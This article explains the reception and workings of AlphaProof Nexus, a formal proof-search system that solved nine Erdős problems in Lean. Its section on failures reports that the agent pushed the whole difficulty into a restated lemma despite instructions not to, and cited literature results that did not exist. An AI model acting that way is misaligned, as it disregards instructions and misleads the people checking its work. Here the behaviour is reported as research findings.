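# How mathematicians, the press and the AI community received AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026

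## The two announcements of May 2026

AlphaProof Nexus is an AI system from Google DeepMind that searches for mathematical proofs and writes them in a language a computer can check. On 21 May 2026, the company posted a paper about it, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues. The paper's main result is that the system proved nine open Erdős problems, questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, out of 353 it attempted.

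One day earlier OpenAI (2026) had announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's belief that n points in the plane have at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs exactly one unit apart. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so Erdős was guessing that the number of such pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. The model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and a group of outside mathematicians checked it. Both companies called their results autonomous, meaning that no human helped search for the proof. The term doesn't cover choosing the problem, stating it or working out what it means.

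People compared the two results immediately, but most of the attention to DeepMind's paper came a few days after it appeared. Its authors posted about it around 25 May, and the main press reports appeared around the same time. *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* (Bastian, 2026), published by the technology site The Decoder, was one of them. DeepMind posted a revised version of the paper on 8 June. The journal *Science* published the paper with a commentary on 8 October, and *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张佳欣, 2026) reported this in China's *Science and Technology Daily* four days later.

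The date of any opinion about the nine proofs matters, because other results followed quickly and nine seemed like more in May than in the week *Science* printed them. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances, three of them on Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In October it released over 700 proofs at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page of a test for AI systems, records that release because it solved many of the test's problems.

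### Erdős and his problems

Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,500 papers with more than 500 co-authors. For most of his career he had no permanent home or job, and he travelled from one mathematician to the next with his belongings in a suitcase or two. He posed questions in his papers and letters, mostly in number theory and in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. He offered cash prizes for many of them, paid out of his own pocket. According to Quanta Magazine, the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for the problems he thought hard or important.

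Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, was the first to gather the whole collection in one place. He began a list for his own use in early 2023 and put it online as erdosproblems.com. The list started with a couple of hundred entries. By August 2026 it had 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Bloom explains on the site that he wants the catalogue to include all the *interesting* problems, by a standard he admits is subjective. He includes any problem that has a prize or appears on one of Erdős's published problem lists, but usually leaves out a passing "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. He also rewrites statements he finds unclear or wordy, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. The text of an "Erdős problem" on the site is therefore often Bloom's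 reading of what Erdős meant.

Erdős problems differ enormously in importance and in how much attention they have received. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, warns against assuming that the name "Erdős problem" guarantees a standard, as "Millennium Prize Problem" does. Some of the problems shaped whole fields, and the unit distance problem is among the best known in its area. Problem 143, which asks how thinly spread certain infinite sets of real numbers must be, carries a $500 prize and grew out of work from the 1930s. Three mathematicians recently settled part of it, and the rest was still open in December 2025. Hardly anyone had tried some of the other problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, an earlier study led by Google DeepMind, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that problem 397 was nearly identical to an exercise from the 2012 selection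 test for China's olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realized that they had solved an Erdős problem.

In August 2026, Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the unsolved Erdős problems he considered both significant and difficult, and he picked 68 of the 652. The selection reflects one mathematician's taste, and he was choosing favourites rather than grading the whole list. Still, it suggests that a system could solve a fair number of open Erdős problems without solving any that specialists care much about.

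### What "open" means

On Erdős Problems, "open" sometimes means only that the editors know of no solution. A disclaimer under each open problem explains that the status reflects the owner's current belief, and that there may be literature he is unaware of. Bloom, the owner, advises visitors more bluntly, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved".

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems whose solutions were already in print. Two months later Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 700 problems then listed as open. They found 13 results worth reporting, but eight of the problems involved already had solutions in the literature. They concluded that these problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty.

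The label "solved" is also a little imprecise. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Huschenbeth (2026) asked on a chat forum for Lean users which statuses should count as open, and Bloom replied that for many problems it is "somewhat of a matter of taste". For instance, a mathematician may prove a statement for all sufficiently large numbers, but checking the remaining cases may require a finite computation that is too long to carry out.

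The label still has some value. By May 2026 people and AI models had spent months searching the literature for forgotten solutions, so a problem still marked open had probably survived more searching than one marked open a year earlier. Age is weaker evidence of difficulty, because a question can stay open for decades when nobody is working on it. Two of the questions AlphaProof Nexus answered date from 1970, and newspapers like to report figures such as 56 years. Tsoukalas and colleagues could also cite several earlier papers on the 1970 problem, number 12 in the catalogue, which is stronger evidence than its age.

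### What Lean checks

DeepMind's system writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every logical step follows. Writing a mathematical statement or proof in such a language is called formalization. The simplest example is a single line, which LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* takes apart piece by piece:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
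```

`one_plus_one` is the theorem's name. The claim is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that both sides work out to the same thing. Lean's kernel, the core program that does the final check, works out both sides, gets 2 and 2, and accepts the proof. If the claim were `1 + 1 = 3`, the kernel would get 2 and 3, and the line would fail.

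A research proof is much longer, but the principle is the same. While the proof is unfinished, its author can fill a gap with the word `sorry`, which Lean provisionally accepts and flags; a finished proof contains none. Lean is attractive for AI because nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. Language models often produce prose arguments with subtle errors that experts have to spend time finding. In a Lean proof, the kernel finds those errors instead.

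A human author can cite a known theorem in half a line, but a Lean proof can use the theorem only if it has been formalized, and Lean's library covers only a small part of mathematics. The unit distance proof ran to 18 pages of prose. A later effort to formalize it took 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI mainly because one deep result it relied on wasn't in the library yet. Formalization also limits what a system like DeepMind's can attempt, because it can't start until the question is written in Lean. The public collection from which DeepMind took its statements, Formal Conjectures, covered only part of Bloom's catalogue, which is where the figure of 353 comes from.

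### How a checked proof can answer the wrong question

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean checks only whether the proof is valid. The manual describes increasingly strict checks, the strictest of which runs a suspect proof in a sealed environment and compares what it proves with a trusted copy of the statement. Even this check does not catch an error in the trusted copy.

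A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the original question. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizes it but forgets the words "greater than 2", the number 2 becomes a counterexample. Lean will correctly accept the disproof because the formal statement is false, but Goldbach's conjecture remains unresolved.

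The error can also come from outside the Lean code. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, sorts misformalizations by cause: a bad translation of a clear statement, an informal statement that left something unsaid, or a source that was itself wrong. The maintainers have fixed 291 of them. Missing conditions are common because mathematicians routinely leave out exceptions that any colleague would fill in. Problem 978, about which powers can divide the values of a polynomial, acquired several extra conditions after repeated attempts to write it in Lean. Feng and colleagues came across a flaw in Erdős's own wording of Problem 75, which Bloom's site had copied accurately from his paper.

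Problem 125, one of DeepMind's nine, contained an unclear word. It asked whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive "density". This usually means natural density, the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set settles on as N grows. For some sets the share never settles, so they have no natural density, which can give a solver an easy "no". Lower density avoids this problem because every set has one. It is roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system first found a proof using natural density. The wording then changed to "lower density", and the system solved that version as well.

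The best figures on how often this happens come from Feng and colleagues, whose agent wrote in prose. Of the 200 answers they could grade, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 were valid but pointless because they relied on faulty readings of the problems. Formal checking would have passed all 63 if someone had formalized the same readings. People had reviewed DeepMind's statements before the system saw them, so its rate should be lower, but the comparison shows why an expert still has to read the statement after Lean has approved the proof, as experts on DeepMind's team did after each solve.

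The risk also depends on the subject. The same paper contains proofs of 44 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). *OEIS Open* (2026), a later test on the same set, rates the risk as relatively low for such conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. A faulty statement also doesn't always invalidate the result. The Lean version of problem 124 at first included an unintended assumption, but the AI proof never used it, so the proof also held for the actual problem.

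### Attention, belief and worth

"Reception" can mean at least three things: how much attention a result gets, whether people believe the proofs are correct, and what they think the result is worth. A result can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts posted what they believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. It briefly caught on on social media, but within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved the question himself in a 1977 paper.

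Lean has checked AlphaProof Nexus's proofs and DeepMind has published them, so the only remaining doubt is whether the nine statements correctly express the intended problems. At first, people who believed OpenAI's proof relied on the mathematicians who had read it. In both cases, showing that a proof is correct doesn't settle how much the result is worth. Feng and colleagues insist that only expert mathematicians can judge the significance of a solved Erdős problem, even when a machine can certify that the solution is correct. People can also accept a result and still be uneasy about it. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, described the unit distance result as correct and as a challenge to the way mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

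Press reports and social media posts are decent evidence of attention but of little else, especially where a report mostly repeats the figures in a paper's abstract. Judging the worth of the results requires the opinions of mathematicians who know the problems, and it matters whether they had read the proofs and whether they worked with the company. Peer review at *Science* shows that referees and editors thought the paper deserved publication there, though a paper with several kinds of result could be accepted for reasons other than the Erdős proofs.

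Judging whether the reception was deserved requires other evidence, starting with DeepMind's own experiment. The company had every reason to present its work well, but its paper reports that it attempted 353 problems, a figure that announcements of AI mathematics usually leave out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarizes a complaint the mathematician Terence Tao made in a lecture that year, that companies announce their successes and not their failures, seldom disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much humans helped or how much of the solution was already in print. Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate, the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. DeepMind's was about 2.5%. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but didn't say how many.

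The extent of human help is harder to establish from a company paper alone. Aarhus University, where DeepMind's co-author Gergely Bérczi works, published its own account, which mentions that he co-wrote the natural-language versions of the system's proofs. A university praising its own researcher isn't neutral, but it has no motive to play down what he did. Later tests, in which other people run other systems on the same problems, are the most independent evidence of how hard the problems were, though they can't show what anyone thought in May.

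## What Google DeepMind's paper reported

DeepMind ran its strongest agent, a language model working in a loop with tools, on all 353 Erdős questions that Formal Conjectures contained in early February 2026. The agent stopped working on a question after 3,000 sessions without a proof. It solved nine, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't select questions from the collection, but they acknowledge that it is biased towards questions that suit Lean.

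The same agent proved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures, or 8.9%, against 2.5% of the Erdős problems. The two rates aren't really comparable, because the OEIS conjectures were filtered first. DeepMind started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini, Google's language model, to pick 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof. Eight of those dropped out when a new version of Lean broke their statements.

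Gemini also wrote the Lean statements for the OEIS set, which made misformalization a bigger worry than with the Erdős problems. The agent first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the right opening terms of the sequence. People then reviewed the results and counted only the 44 proofs whose statements they judged correct and previously unproved.

### From a simple loop to the full system

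The paper describes four agents, labelled A to D. They all start from a Lean file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the model may edit, so it can add definitions and intermediate lemmas but can't change the statement. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the model fills that in too.

In agent A, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem and edits the file, which Lean then tries to compile. If that fails, Lean's error message goes into the model's next turn. When a session ends with gaps still in the proof, the model adds a comment with lessons from that session, and the next session continues from the same file. Several of these loops run independently in parallel, and all stop once one has a complete proof. A separate program then checks that the theorem is still the original one and that the proof uses no extra axioms.

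Agent B adds AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to prove olympiad-level statements in Lean through reinforcement learning. Gemini can leave a gap in its argument and send the missing step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or nothing. A disproof is useful because it shows that the step is false.

Agent C doesn't have AlphaProof, but its loops share their work. They put their unfinished proofs, which the paper calls sketches, into a common pool, and each new session starts from a sketch in that pool. To decide which sketches deserve more work, the agent needs some measure of progress, and Lean can only report whether a proof is finished. DeepMind therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank sketches in groups of up to seven by how clear, plausible and novel they were. The rankings became Elo ratings, as in chess. Each new session picks one of the 64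 highest-rated sketches, using this score:

q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

Here q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the agent has picked it, and V is the total number of picks across the group. After 100 picks, the second term gives a bonus of 2 to a sketch the agent has never picked and 0.2 to one it has picked nine times, which keeps the search from always returning to the same sketch.

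Agent D has both AlphaProof and the shared pool, and runs ten loops at once. It also stores every lemma that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so no loop has to repeat the work. DeepMind used this agent for the 353 Erdős questions and the 492 OEIS conjectures.

### The simplest agent also proved all nine

After the main run, DeepMind tried the other agents on the nine questions that agent D had solved. Agent A also proved all nine, which the researchers call surprising. They had chosen D because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute A's success to better language models and Lean's feedback.

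For this comparison, A and B each made 100 independent attempts per question, while C and D each made ten attempts with ten loops per attempt. D was about two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but cost roughly twice as much on the other four questions in the main comparison. AlphaProof couldn't prove any of the nine by itself, and neither could agent A with smaller Gemini models. Most of the capability therefore seems to have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro working with Lean, with the extra components mainly reducing the cost of the hardest cases. *OEIS Open* later tested a single loop with three tools on the same OEIS conjectures.

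DeepMind tested A only on questions that D had already solved, so the comparison can't show which agent would have solved more of the 353. A might have solved some that D missed. The savings on 125 and 138 are rough estimates, because they are based on ten attempts by D at each question and costs varied a lot between attempts. Problem 125 does seem hard for machines, though. In *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), every attempt at it by a later system ran into Lean's time limits.

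The "few hundred dollars" figure excludes AlphaProof's computing time, about $60 per problem, and the much larger amount spent on the 344 questions that the agent failed to solve. The paper says that finding the tractable problems was a significant investment, but gives no total. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof. The real figure may be higher, since failed attempts ran to the session limit.

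### Problem 125 and the gaps between sums

Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, or equivalently the sums of distinct powers of 3: 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27 and so on. Set B is defined the same way in base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. The question is whether a positive share of all whole numbers can be written as a number from A plus a number from B.

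A simple count suggests that they should. Up to N, there are about N^0.63 numbers in A and N^0.5 in B, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to cover every number up to N if the sums are spread evenly. Erdős conjectured in 1996 that the sums have positive density, according to *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (Hasler and Melfi, 2024). Hasler and Melfi did not settle the conjecture. According to primereboot, a website that copied Bloom's page in January 2026, they showed that the number of sums up to x grows at least as fast as x^0.9777, and that the lower density of the sums is at most about 0.696.

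But the sums aren't spread evenly. The powers of 3 below 3^4 = 81 add up to 40, and the powers of 4 below 4^3 = 64 add up to 21. The largest sum without 64 or 81 is therefore 61, so 62 and 63 are not sums. They are the first two missing numbers listed in OEIS's *Sums of distinct powers of 3 and powers of 4*, followed by 143, 144 and 207.

A much longer gap begins at 207. The next powers are 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256, and all the smaller powers add up to only 121 + 85 = 206, so every number from 207 to 242 is missing. A similar gap appears whenever a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both close to some large number M. The smaller powers of 3 add up to about M/2 and the smaller powers of 4 to about M/3, so together they reach only about 5M/6, and the numbers between there and M are missing.

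One gap of this kind doesn't settle the question, because the numbers beyond M might make up for it. The proof shows that they don't:

1. Start with any N₀, and let s be the share of numbers below N₀ that are sums.
2. Choose 3^k and 4^m so close together, compared with their size, that even N₀ times the difference between them is tiny. Let M be the smaller of the two.
3. Take any sum a + b below M × N₀. Split a into a multiple of 3^k plus a remainder, and b into a multiple of 4^m plus a remainder.
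4. Because 3^k and 4^m are almost equal, a + b is M × y plus a leftover. Here y is the sum of the two multipliers, and the leftover is never much more than 5M/6.
5. The multipliers also have only the digits 0 and 1 in their bases, so y is itself one of the sums, and it is below N₀.

The numbers below M × N₀ can be divided into N₀ blocks of length M. Only a share s of the blocks can contain the start of any sums, and the sums fill at most about five sixths of each of those blocks. So at most about 5s/6 of the numbers below M × N₀ are sums. Repeating the argument from M × N₀ reduces the share again, and after enough rounds it is as small as you like. The published proof uses a factor of 0.99 per round instead of five sixths, which is enough. A classical theorem of Dirichlet guarantees infinitely many close pairs of powers. It applies because no power of 3 equals a power of 4, apart from 1.

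The lower density of the sums is therefore zero, and the answer to the question is no. The counting argument fails because many different pairs give the same sum. In a November 2023 comment on the OEIS entry, Hasler had called the study of the gaps crucial for proving Erdős's conjecture, but the gaps turned out to be the key to disproving it. The result leaves open whether the set has a natural density. The share of sums could rise again between the scales where it is tiny, and if it does so indefinitely, the set has no natural density.

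The paper includes a sample of the agent's work on this problem. AlphaProof had proved every piece except the main lemma, which states that the density is zero. Gemini then split that lemma into smaller ones, including ones on the existence of close powers and the gap they cause. AlphaProof proved these in less than three minutes.

### Problem 12 and the 56 years

Erdős and András Sárközy posed problem 12 in 1970. The question is how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the documentation for the Lean version, gives the example of the squares of the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 9, 49, 121 and 361. There are roughly √N/log N of these squares up to N. Part (i) is whether a set can be slightly denser, with its number of members up to N staying above a fixed multiple of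 √N. Part (ii) is whether that number must repeatedly fall below N^(1−c) for every such set, for some fixed c greater than zero.

The agent built its sets from widely spaced blocks of numbers, each running from some P to at most 1.1P. If a is the smallest of three numbers a, b and c in the same block, then b + c is more than 2a but less than 3a, so a can't divide it. Combining the blocks is harder, so the agent gave each block its own odd prime p. Every number in the block is a multiple of p, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that such numbers exist.

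Suppose that a divides b + c, and that b is in a later block than a. Then p, the prime for a's block, also divides b + c. But when divided by p, b leaves remainder 1 and c leaves remainder 0 or 1, so b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2. Since p is at least 3, p cannot divide b + c, which is a contradiction. The rest of the proof chooses the block sizes so that each block contains enough numbers to keep the count high until the next one begins. For part (ii), the resulting set has at least N^(1−ε) members up to N, for every ε above zero and all large enough N, so the answer is no.

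The published proofs also use blocks that contain no three evenly spaced numbers, to rule out b + c = 2a. This is unnecessary, because b and c are both larger than a. Tsoukalas and colleagues cite the combination of the Chinese remainder theorem with sets that avoid evenly spaced numbers as an example of the agent's sophisticated constructions, which somewhat oversells this proof. They also report that, after they shared the solutions, it emerged that a minor change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both parts. The mathematicians who found partial results in the meantime had evidently missed it.

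According to the paper, the agent solved "two questions that had been open for 56 years". These are parts (i) and (ii) of a single problem, number 12, and are the only items among the nine that date from 1970. They aren't independent, since a set that answers part (ii) also answers part (i). The agent proved them separately because Formal Conjectures lists them as separate theorems. A third part, on whether the reciprocals of such a set can add up to infinity, was still open when the paper appeared, and the paper says it looks difficult.

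### How the nine are counted

The nine results are Lean statements, and they come from seven numbered problems in Bloom's catalogue.

| Item | Year | What the agent proved | Place in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | A set as described above can stay above a multiple of √N | One of three parts |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | Such a set can have at least N^(1−ε) members up to N | One of three parts; implies 12(i) |
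| 26 | 1995 | A counterexample to a more general version of the question | Variant that Erdős didn't pose |
| 125 | 1996 | The sums have lower density zero | Main question, after rewording |
| 138 | 1981 | The differences between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit | Variant |
| 152 | 1994 | If all the pairwise sums of a large set are different, many of them have no neighbouring sum | Main question |
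| 741(i) | 1994 | If a set's sums have positive upper density, it splits into two sets whose sums do too | One of two parts, after rewording |
| 741(ii) | 1994 | Some set has sums covering every number, but however it is split, one half's sums have ever longer gaps | The other part |
| 846 | 1992 | An infinite set of points can satisfy a local condition on lines without being a finite union of sets with no three points on a line | Main question |

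By this count the agent fully answered four problems: 125, 152, 741 and 846. It also answered two of the three parts of problem 12, and one variant each of problems 26 and 138. The variant of problem 26 came from the mathematician Gérald Tenenbaum, and primereboot's copy of Bloom's page still marked it as open in January 2026. The paper's table labels both variants, but the abstract gives only the total, "9 of 353 open Erdős problems".

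The 2.5% is still a fair success rate if the 353 are also separate Lean statements, as the main text describes them. Dividing seven by 353 would then mix catalogue entries with Lean statements. "Nine Erdős problems" is less precise, because most readers would take it to mean nine separate catalogue entries.

According to the paper, an internal OpenAI model found the answer to 846 independently of DeepMind's agent, and users of Bloom's site traced another route to it through an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. These findings don't affect the Lean proof's validity, but they weaken the case that only DeepMind's system could have solved the problem.

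The proof for 138 is short and concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which any colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue must contain k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It shows that W(k+1) is at least W(k) + k. The proof starts with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that doesn't contain k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, giving each a colour that doesn't complete a sequence of k + 1 evenly spaced numbers of one colour.

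You could get stuck only if the new number would complete both a red sequence and a blue one. If the red numbers were 2 apart and the blue ones 3 apart, the number six places back would belong to both sequences and have to be both colours. The same happens with any two possible spacings, because both are smaller than k. Agents A and B needed far more money than D to find this argument, so a proof that is expensive for a machine to find isn't necessarily long or deep.

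Erdős thought he could construct the set that part (ii) of problem 741 asks for but "could never quite finish the proof", according to primereboot's *Problem #741*, another copy from Bloom's catalogue. The agent's construction starts with all the whole numbers and removes all but one number from a long stretch around each of a series of rapidly growing scales. Certain runs of consecutive numbers are then sums only if you use the number left in the stretch. When someone splits the set in two, only one half gets that number, so the other half's sums miss the whole run. The runs get longer at each scale, so the sums of at least one half have arbitrarily long gaps.

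### Results outside the Erdős problems

The paper's most substantial result may be in algebraic geometry. DeepMind gave the agent eight problems from that field, four of them open, and it solved two of the open ones. One had been open for about 15 years and concerns monomials, which are products of variables such as x²y. Given two different monomials of the same degree in three variables, one can count the monomials of each degree that divide at least one of them. For x²y and yz², the counts from degree 0 to degree 3 are 1, 3, 4 and 2. The agent proved that such a sequence is always log-concave, meaning that the square of each inner term is at least the product of its two neighbours. In this example, 3² is more than 1 × 4, and 4² is more than 3 × 2.

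Researchers already knew that log-concavity fails for many similar sequences with more variables or more starting monomials, and this was the main case left. The agent proved that the sequence's second difference, the change in the increase from one term to the next, is never more than 2. The log-concavity inequality follows immediately when the second difference is zero or negative, so only the values 1 and 2 need a detailed case analysis.

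In convex optimization, the agent worked on anchored gradient descent-ascent, a method for minimizing a quantity over one set of variables while maximizing it over another. The method moves both sets in small steps and keeps pulling them back towards the starting point. The agent proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a faster rate than earlier work had proved. DeepMind had not specified how to choose the step sizes, so the agent had to find a rule and a proof that it works at the same time. Other researchers have since extended the result.

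The agent also proved a 1996 graph theory conjecture from the computer program Graffiti. It helped settle a question from the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list, with more human guidance than it had on the Erdős problems.

The OEIS proofs are more modest. One confirms a formula for roughly how many subsets of the numbers 1 to n have a whole-number average. According to the paper, the two OEIS conjectures it presents in detail had probably received little attention, and much of the work on the subset formula was in finding it. The paper describes the proof as useful because it confirms an expert's guess without anyone having to work through the tedious steps.

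### The failures

DeepMind also examined the agent's highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the problems it had failed to solve. Often the agent had moved the entire difficulty into one lemma, which restated the original question in slightly different words and had `sorry` in place of a proof. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. In other sketches, the agent relied on lemmas that it described as established results from the literature, but people checked and found that the results didn't exist.

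Neither fault could have produced a false success, because both left a `sorry` in the proof. But the rating model had ranked these sketches highest, which suggests that on hard problems it rated sketches that looked close to complete above ones that had made real progress.

According to the paper, the system's successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Lean's library is well developed and problems often break down into manageable pieces. The paper states that "even most Erdős problems remain out of reach", and that problems requiring extensive new theory are even further away. It also reports that results vary a lot from one run to the next. Some of the 344 failures may therefore have been bad luck, and a second run with the same agent could have produced a different total.

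## What the human mathematicians did

Google DeepMind's paper has 20 authors, and a statement near the end lists what each did. Only one, Gergely Bérczi, works outside Google. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* calls him the first research mathematician to work with the system. His department says he found problems for it to try, checked its solutions and helped turn its proofs into ordinary mathematical prose.

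The paper's own statement describes Bérczi's role in almost the same words, so the Aarhus article isn't independent confirmation of it. Tsoukalas and colleagues also name other people who did the same jobs:

| Task | Authors who did it |
|---|---|
| Identifying problems and validating solutions | Tsoukalas, Firsching, Bérczi, Suggala, Wagner |
| Writing Lean statements | Firsching, Tsoukalas, Surina, Ruiz, Michalewski, Chaudhuri, Wieser |
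| Coordinating the large runs on open problems | Kovsharov, Shirobokov, Tsoukalas, Surina, Yu, Chaudhuri |
| Writing the natural-language proofs | Bérczi, Wagner, Firsching, Tsoukalas, Surina, Grosu |

George Tsoukalas, who led the use of the system on research mathematics, had a part in all four.

The paper gives its authors' employers but not their fields. Bérczi is the one who is most clearly a research mathematician. According to his web page, he finished his doctorate in 2008, spent nine years at Oxford and two at ETH Zürich, and now heads a group in algebraic geometry at Aarhus. He had already used reinforcement learning to guess a counting formula in his own research, worked on several tests of AI mathematics, and been an early tester of AI Co-Mathematician, a separate DeepMind system that works in ordinary prose. A mathematician without that experience with AI might find AlphaProof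 Nexus much harder to use.

At least two of the others are also mathematicians. Adam Zsolt Wagner, a combinatorialist, co-wrote a 2025 paper with Terence Tao and others on using AI to explore mathematical problems. Moritz Firsching is listed first on the Formal Conjectures paper and is writing up one of AlphaProof Nexus's results for a separate paper.

### Choosing the problems

DeepMind ran the agent on every Erdős statement in the collection, so Bérczi didn't pick the nine Erdős problems in the headlines, though readers of the Aarhus article might assume he did. Gemini picked the OEIS conjectures, so the problems that Bérczi and his four colleagues identified were presumably the ones from other fields. He may well have supplied some of the eight in algebraic geometry, though the paper doesn't match people to problems. If so, his main contribution was to the part of the paper with the log-concavity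 theorem, not to the nine Erdős results.

Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the open-source community determined the Erdős set by choosing what to formalize. That community overlaps with DeepMind, which runs Formal Conjectures, the collection the agent worked on. The paper on that collection has eleven authors, five of whom also co-wrote the AlphaProof Nexus paper. There is no sign that anyone chose statements to suit the agent, and its 344 failures would be strange if they had.

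### Stating them in Lean

*Formal Conjectures* thanks about 60 contributors by name, including Franz Huschenbeth, who asked on the Lean forum which problems should count as open, and Mario Krenn, who worked with DeepMind on quantum optics. To add a problem, a contributor writes it as an unproved Lean theorem, along with any definitions that Lean's library lacks. A reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics then checks it. Six formalization specialists audited the general setup and the first set of problems before the public release in May 2025. Contributors wrote the early statements entirely by hand, but most now use AI tools to draft them.

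The work is difficult because Lean applies every definition literally. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power above its degree, and those coefficients are zero, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. In problem 1054, a misplaced bracket changed which expression the limit applied to.

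The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations. In 252 of them, the people writing the Lean had mistranslated a clear statement. In the other 39, the source had left something unstated or was itself wrong.

To catch these slips, contributors prove simple facts about their definitions. Such tests and supporting lemmas make up 36% of the collection. The maintainers also regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the statements. When a prover settles a statement listed as open, a person inspects the result and usually finds that the statement was wrong.

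When the maintainers audited 100 statements from the collection, they found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the original. The sample came from solved problems and tests, so the rate for open Erdős problems could differ. Errors like these are why DeepMind had to recheck each statement the agent proved.

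### Two corrections to "density"

In two of the nine cases, the agent's first proof solved a version of the problem that Erdős probably didn't intend. Both problems used the word "density", which meant natural density in the Lean statements, and not every set has a natural density.

For problem 125, the correction to lower density made the result stronger but didn't change the answer. A set whose lower density is zero can't have a positive natural density, so the later proof also answers the earlier question. The reverse isn't true, because a set without a natural density can still have a positive lower density.

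Correcting the statement of problem 741(i) reversed the answer. The problem asks whether a set A whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts, each with the same property. The agent first proved that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, which is roughly the highest level to which a set's share of the numbers up to n keeps returning as n grows. After the team changed the statement, the agent proved that the answer is yes.

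The second proof divides the whole numbers into blocks, each far longer than all the earlier ones together, and assigns the members of A to two halves, alternating by block. At the end of a block assigned to the first half, that half's sums make up a sizeable share of all the numbers so far. By the end of the next block, their share has fallen close to zero and the second half's share has risen. Each share keeps returning to a high level, so both sets of sums have positive upper density. Neither share settles, so the same split would fail if the question were about natural density.

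Tsoukalas and colleagues present these cases as evidence that the agent helps detect misformalizations. This is fair, since its proofs exposed them, but the agent had no way to check whether it had answered the right question. People who knew the subject had to read the result, work out what Erdős had meant and decide on a new statement.

### While the agent was searching

One of Tao's complaints about AI mathematics was that outsiders can't tell how much humans helped. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that mathematically skilled users may have steered the search with unpublished prompts.

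Users can give AlphaProof Nexus mathematical hints, either as notes in ordinary language or as background results in Lean. But the paper includes the full prompt for agent A, the simple loop that later proved all nine results, and only the Lean file changes from one problem to the next. The rest is general advice and encouragement, including a reminder that George Dantzig solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This is good evidence that the agent didn't need hints from people to find any of the nine proofs.

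People were much more involved in problem 57 from Ben Green's list, which asks whether two collections of functions on a group are the same. The agent first solved a version with real-valued functions. Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions, and the agent couldn't immediately solve that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements. The team stated in Lean that this example settles the question, and the agent proved it. The agent worked alone each time it searched for a proof, but in the last search it only had to confirm a specific example.

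### Checking and writing up the proofs

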